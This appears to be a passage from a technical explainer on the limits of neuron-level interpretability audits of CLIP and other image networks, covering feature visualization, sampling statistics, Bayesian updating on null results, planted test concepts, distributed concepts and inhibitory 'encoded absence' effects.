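*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for feature visualization, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Suppose someone knows only which images activate a neuron most and least, and how strongly. For any neuron and any method of predicting its other activations, there is another neuron with the same two extremes for which the method is wrong on at least one image by at least half the neuron's range. Always guessing the midpoint would do no worse. The result still holds if both neurons must come from networks trained in the usual way, by reducing errors on training data. The theorem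 covers only the two extreme images, but the formula above extends the idea to a whole probe set, since each extra image fixes the activation at one more point and leaves the rest undetermined.

Geirhos and colleagues also built a real example by giving a ResNet-50 extra units that stayed silent on natural images. The network's accuracy on ImageNet's validation images did not change, but feature visualization now produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the altered layer. An audit with ImageNet photos would have missed the change.

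### Whether smoothness or the weights can settle it

A natural reply is that training doesn't produce such contrived neurons. If networks treat similar images similarly, an auditor could estimate the response to a missing image from its neighbours. This requires a limit $L$ on how much the activation can change per unit of distance between two images:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Suppose the nearest probe image to an accordion photo is 50 units away. If $L$ is 0.1, their activations differ by at most 5 standard deviations, a useful bound. If $L$ is 1, they could differ by as much as 50, more than the invented lighthouse neuron's whole range. Geirhos and colleagues found that knowing $L$ helps only when it is small, and then only to tell whether an activation is closer to the neuron's maximum or its minimum.

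Pixel similarity is a poor guide to how CLIP will respond, because CLIP can react strongly to modest changes in an image. Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" over 1,000 ImageNet photos, changing 7.6% of the pixels on average. A classifier built on CLIP then labelled 95.4% of the photos "waste container".

Smoothness also gives no reason to prefer the model that does not respond to accordions. A neuron that responds to accordions is not contrived in the way that a neuron that responds to one stored image is. If CLIP's training data included thousands of captioned accordions, ordinary training could well have produced such a neuron. To argue that it didn't, the auditor would need to know something about the training data or the model.

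An auditor with access to the model can inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two models that respond differently to some image must have different weights, so the two-model argument doesn't rule out this kind of evidence. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) analyzed the weights of CLIP's attention heads without using any images. They studied the last four layers of a vision transformer. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head has a matrix that determines what information it passes on.

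1. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits each head's matrix into 64 pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction that the head reads from and one that it writes to, with a number for the strength of the connection.
2. The program converts the directions into CLIP's shared space for pictures and text.
3. It describes each direction as a weighted sum of a few concept names, favouring names that are related to one another.

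For one head, the strongest direction came out as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar names.

This avoids gaps in a probe set, but it still needs a list of names. If a direction represents a red apple and the list has only "red" and "apple", picking the nearest name captures only the color or the fruit. The weighted sum can combine the two, but some concepts can't be expressed by any combination of names on the list. The direction also shows only what a head can write. Whether the head writes it for an accordion photo depends on the photo and on where the head attends.

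The method applies to attention heads in transformers, whereas the original audits studied channels in a ResNet. Bu and Gandelsman explain that methods that split a transformer's output into contributions from each layer don't carry over to a ResNet, because each ResNet block sets negative values to zero. Inspecting the weights can reveal a concept that an audit missed, but finding nothing still applies only to the components and concept names that the auditor tried.

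### What a count of zero rules out

An audit that finds nothing still rules something out. If a share $q$ of a large bin shows accordions, 20 random images from it will include none with probability $(1-q)^{20}$. This drops below 5% when $q$ is more than about 14%. After finding no accordions in 20 images, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that they make up less than about 14% of the bin. For $n$ images the limit is

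$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 95% means that if accordions made up more than 14% of the bin, at least 95% of such samples would include one. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the share is below 14%. That probability would also depend on how common the auditor expected accordions to be.

The limit holds only if the annotator notices every accordion. If the annotator notices only a share $s$ of them, the chance of recording none is $(1-sq)^n$, and the limit rises to $q_{\max}/s$.

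| Images labelled, none marked | Annotator notices all | Three in four | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 19% | 28% | No limit |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

If an annotator notices only one accordion in ten, there is more than a 5% chance that they will label none in a sample of 20 images, even if every image in the bin shows an accordion. An annotator who doesn't know what an accordion is would find none in any number of images.

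Even with perfect labels, the 14% limit means that up to about 83,000 of the 600,000 pictures in the invented audit's lowest bin could show accordions. The limit also holds only for a single concept chosen in advance. An auditor who wants to be 95% confident about 1,000 absent concepts at once can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, as *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* does in its own bound. With 20 images, the limit for each concept then rises from 14% to 39%.

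None of these figures puts an upper limit on how strongly the neuron responds to accordions. Suppose the million probe images include five of accordions, and all five are among the 50 images in the top bin. The neuron's response to each accordion is then close to its strongest response to any probe image. An auditor who draws 20 of the 50 at random will still miss all five about 7% of the time.

The same paper's bound on recall gives no limit here either, because it depends on how many images containing the concept the auditor has found, and the auditor has found none.

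Testing twenty photos of accordions would answer the question more directly, as the searched images did for the Trump neuron. If none of them produced an activation above 4 standard deviations, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that less than 14% of such photos do. But this result would cover only photos like the ones tested, so the auditor would learn little from twenty studio shots about photos of a street musician half hidden by a crowd.

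The limit from a bin likewise applies only to the collection the images came from. Even if an auditor finds no accordions among 3,000 strongly activating street photos, accordions could fill the top bin for a collection of concert photos.

### How much a failed search should change one's mind

It would be wrong to conclude that a failed search is worthless. If an audit would probably have found the concept, finding nothing is good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond to it. What matters is the detection probability $d$, the chance that the audit reports the concept if the neuron does respond. Let $\pi$ be the auditor's belief, before the audit, that the neuron responds to accordions. If the audit never reports a concept by mistake, Bayes' rule gives

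$$P(\text{responds}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

| Detection probability | Starting belief 10% | Starting belief 50% | Starting belief 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

If an auditor starts with a 50% belief that a concept is present, a weak audit that finds nothing lowers that belief only to 41%, while a strong one lowers it to 5%. An audit that could not have found the concept leaves the belief at 50%. A starting belief of 90% isn't unusual, since an auditor might think it very likely that a neuron for the film *Titanic* also responds to ships. Even if a strong audit found no response to ships, there would still be a 31% chance that the neuron responds to them.

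The same audit can be much more likely to detect a concept at some response strengths than at others. Suppose the invented audit's million pictures include ten of accordions, and the annotator recognises 80% of those sampled. The table shows the results if all ten fall in the same bin and the auditor starts with a prior probability of 50%.

| Bin that holds the accordions | Detection probability | Belief after finding nothing |
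|---|---|---|
| 5 (12 to 16 standard deviations) | 98% | 1.5% |
| 4 (8 to 12) | 30% | 41% |
| 3 (4 to 8) | 1.7% | 49.6% |
| 2 (0 to 4) | 0.04% | 50% |

So the auditor could fairly say that accordions probably don't activate the neuron as strongly as the top pictures do, but the audit provides almost no evidence against the possibility that they activate it moderately.

Repeating the search helps only if the repeats can fail for different reasons. Suppose the image source has a 50% chance of containing no accordions, and an audit has a 95% chance of detecting the accordion concept, if it is present, when the source does contain them. The audit then has a 47.5% chance of detecting the concept if it is present, and one failed audit lowers a 50% belief in its presence to 34%. Five independent failures would lower that belief to about 4%. But if all five audits use the same source, the belief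 never falls below one third, because a source without accordions would make every audit fail. Switching to a second source would be more useful than running a sixth audit with the first.

### Estimating the detection probability with planted examples

An auditor can estimate $d$ by hiding known examples in the audit and checking whether the annotator finds them.

1. The auditor chooses some test concepts and collects images that certainly show them.
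2. For each concept, the auditor decides how common it should be and how strongly a neuron might respond to it. The auditor then adds the images to the bins for those activations, whatever the neuron's real response.
3. The auditor draws images from the bins as usual.
4. The annotator chooses categories and labels the images without knowing that any of them are planted.
5. The auditor counts how many of the test concepts appear in the annotator's report.

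Assigning the activations artificially, like adding $10h(x)$ to the lighthouse neuron, creates a response that the auditor knows about, so any missed concept is a failure of the audit. The auditor has to remove the planted images before calculating percentages for the real neuron.

If the annotator reports 6 of 20 planted concepts, the estimated detection probability is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. For detection probabilities in that range, finding nothing lowers a 50% belief that a concept is present to between 47% and 31%. If the annotator finds all 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that the detection probability is at least 86%. The auditor would need 59 planted concepts and no misses to show with the same confidence that it is at least 95%.

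The estimate depends on how closely the planted concepts match the real ones. Planting close-ups of accordions would overstate the audit's sensitivity to accordions in the background. An annotator who spots every planted dog could still miss a Ghanaian television logo. The test also leaves out the risk that the source contains no examples, because the planted images are certain to be in the bins. If the annotator finds 90% of planted accordions but the source has only a 50% chance of containing any, the detection probability is 45%.

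People can only plant concepts that someone has thought of. To estimate how well an audit finds concepts the annotator does not expect, someone else should choose the test concepts, ideally someone with different knowledge and interests.

### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Even a perfect audit of one neuron may miss a concept that the model represents by combining several. Goh and colleagues note that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. For example, CLIP represents Mike Pence by combining the Trump neuron with others. They also caution that CLIP may represent individual African countries by combining neurons, even though the main model has only three neurons for regions of Africa.

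The team studied such combinations for emotions, because English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. For sentences such as "I feel jealous", the team calculated which image neurons contribute most to a match with the text. Jealousy was roughly "success" plus "grumpy", boredom was "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and surprise was "celebration" plus "shock". Some combinations also subtract a neuron, such as "intimate", which was "soft smile" plus "heart" minus "sick". To check these approximate results, the team ran a blank image through the model and raised the activation of the most important neuron for each emotion. This increased the match with the emotion word.

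An audit of the "grumpy" neuron would probably find scowling faces and complaints but not jealousy. Suppose the "success" and "grumpy" neurons are each strongly active for 1% of images, independently of each other, and an image suggests jealousy when both neurons are strongly active. Then only 1% of the images that strongly activate "grumpy" would suggest jealousy, and there is an 82% chance that a sample of 20 would include none. If one did appear, the annotator would probably group that single jealous face with the many grumpy ones.

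Even small combinations of neurons can be useful. Goh and colleagues built a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes that used only three CLIP neurons per class on average. The right class was among its top five predictions 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far above chance. One bird neuron contributed to the classes for bald eagles, magpies, albatrosses and several others. An auditor who looked only for an albatross neuron could easily conclude that CLIP has no representation of albatrosses.

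Auditing combinations one at a time isn't practical, because 2,560 neurons form about 3.3 million pairs. It is easier to start with a concept, collect images of it, and train a simple classifier on all the neurons at once. If the classifier recognises new examples, the layer encodes the concept by the definition above, though this doesn't show that the model normally uses it. If the classifier fails, there may have been too few examples, or detecting the concept may need a more complex calculation.

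### Effects that the activation alone does not show

Auditors might also switch a neuron off and test whether CLIP still recognises accordions just as well. If it does, that is only weak evidence that the neuron has nothing to do with accordions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) explain in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that many neurons in CLIP encode the same concept, so others can make up for the missing one.

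They studied transformer versions of CLIP, where a neuron has a separate activation for each patch of the image. These neurons have almost no direct influence on the final image vector. Most of their influence passes through later attention heads. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the second-order effect. In simplified form, it is

$$\phi(I)=\sum_h\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\,v_h$$

where $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation on patch $i$ of image $I$, $a_i^h(I)$ is how much head $h$ attends to that patch, and $v_h$ is the fixed direction in which the head passes on the neuron's signal.

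Replacing these effects with their averages for all the neurons in one layer at once reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 29.6%. Averaging the activations themselves and letting the later layers adjust reduced it only to 52.3%. The gap suggests that the later layers partly compensate for the change, which would hide a neuron's contribution in a test that switches it off.

For each neuron, the second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Removing a neuron's effect from the other images barely changed accuracy. If a neuron matters for 2% of images, a random sample of 20 will include none of those images 67% of the time. Activation bins should do better, because they favour images with strong activations. But the formula for the second-order effect multiplies activation by attention. A neuron may be highly active on a patch that gets little attention from the later heads,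 and only moderately active on a patch that gets a lot. The images on which the neuron has most influence could therefore be in the middle bins.

The 2% figure doesn't mean an auditor can ignore moderate activations. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the size of the effect, while an audit ranks them by activation. The earlier measurements on ResNet-50 used activation rankings too, and most of a neuron's effect came from images outside its top few percent. Those measurements also included every route from the neuron to the output.

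Some neurons also affected concepts that seem unrelated. One neuron's descriptions included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed both boats and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate pictures that would mislead CLIP. When CLIP had to choose between dogs and deer, pictures based on the most relevant neurons fooled it 22.7% of the time on average, compared with 0.3% for pictures based on random neurons. The success rate for the other four pairs of classes was lower, between 5% and 8%. An auditor who noticed only the cars might have ruled out boats, even though a second concept like this can change CLIP's answer.

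In the ResNet versions of CLIP that Goh and colleagues audited, a neuron's signal also reaches the output by several routes, because a set of attention heads combines the image's locations into one vector after the last filter layer. Bu and Gandelsman separated each neuron's contribution through each head in a larger ResNet-based CLIP, which has 48 heads.

A single direction in CLIP's image-text space approximates the contribution of a neuron-head pair better than that of a whole neuron. Using one direction for each pair kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while using one for each whole neuron lowered it to 66.9%, and using four lowered it to 70.0%. A neuron can therefore pass on several kinds of information, although an audit records only one activation per image for it.

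One neuron responded to butterflies, but its contribution through one head was largest for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. An annotator would probably put these pictures in the butterfly category, and the plot would not show that the model can treat them separately. Comparisons with text also missed the distinction. The automatic description of this neuron-head pair included "butterfly" but nothing about clothing, and the pair's direction matched "butterfly" much better than "butterfly clothing". Bu and Gandelsman found this kind of sub-concept by having ChatGPT compare the top images and then checking the results by hand.

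They found such pairs in all six neurons they inspected, but this doesn't show how common such pairs are. They drew the six from a group of 30 neurons that each closely matched an English word, and looked at only about five pairs per neuron. Some pairs also responded to unrelated things, so dividing neurons further doesn't guarantee one concept per part. The finding is still a reason for auditors not to treat the neuron as the smallest unit that can carry a concept.

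### Neurons that respond to a concept's absence

A neuron can also depend on a concept that never appears in the images that excite it. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence, which they define as a case where adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly because the image lacks another breed's snout.

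To respond to the absence of a concept, a neuron needs an input that excites it and a negative connection from a detector for that concept. If a neuron computes "dog minus spaniel", its most activating images show dogs that aren't spaniels. An annotator who labels what is visible will write "dog". The absence of spaniels is part of the reason for the strong activation, but we would also expect no spaniels in the top bin if the neuron were unrelated to them.

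Hesse and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on ImageNet, none of them CLIP. For every neuron in the last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The average activations for two of the networks were:

| Patch pasted into the image | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random patch | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Patch that activates the neuron most | 3.88 | 0.25 |
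| Patch that activates the neuron least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches lowered the activation significantly more than random patches did for all 512 neurons in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer.

These counts show that inhibition is very common, but they don't show that almost every neuron encodes the absence of something recognisable. Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activation, so some drop was likely. In the first two networks, the measured activation was also an average over the whole image, so a strongly negative corner would lower it. The examples they examined by hand are better evidence that inhibition can be meaningful. For example, one neuron important for Border collies was inhibited by Leonbergers, another breed of dog.

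They also tested whether inhibition affects the network's answers. Pasting eight inhibiting patches into an image changed ResNet-50's prediction 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing a Leonberger also adds evidence for Leonbergers. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, predictions changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches, so inhibition alone had an effect, but a much smaller one.

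An activation-range audit is better suited than a list of top images to finding concepts that inhibit a neuron, because it includes negative activations before the network sets them to zero. Goh and colleagues used these negative activations to find that rainbow flags inhibit the Trump neuron. But an inhibiting concept won't reach the negative bins if it always appears with something that excites the neuron more strongly. Suppose dogs raise an activation by 8 standard deviations and spaniels lower it by 6. Since spaniels are dogs, pictures of them land around 2 standard deviations, among the hundreds of thousands of pictures that barely activate the neuron. The top bin contains other dogs, the negative bins contain no dogs, and 20 labeled pictures from the crowded bin will probably not include a spaniel.

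An experiment on skin images shows why such an oversight can matter. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on images in which a colourful patch appeared with every harmless lesion but no malignant one. They then used a standard correction to stop the network from treating the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. When they added patches to malignant images, the network still classified only 17% of them correctly, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Correcting for this as well raised the figure to 43%. An annotator looking at the images that most strongly activated the "malignant" output would have seen no patches and so had no reason to mention them.
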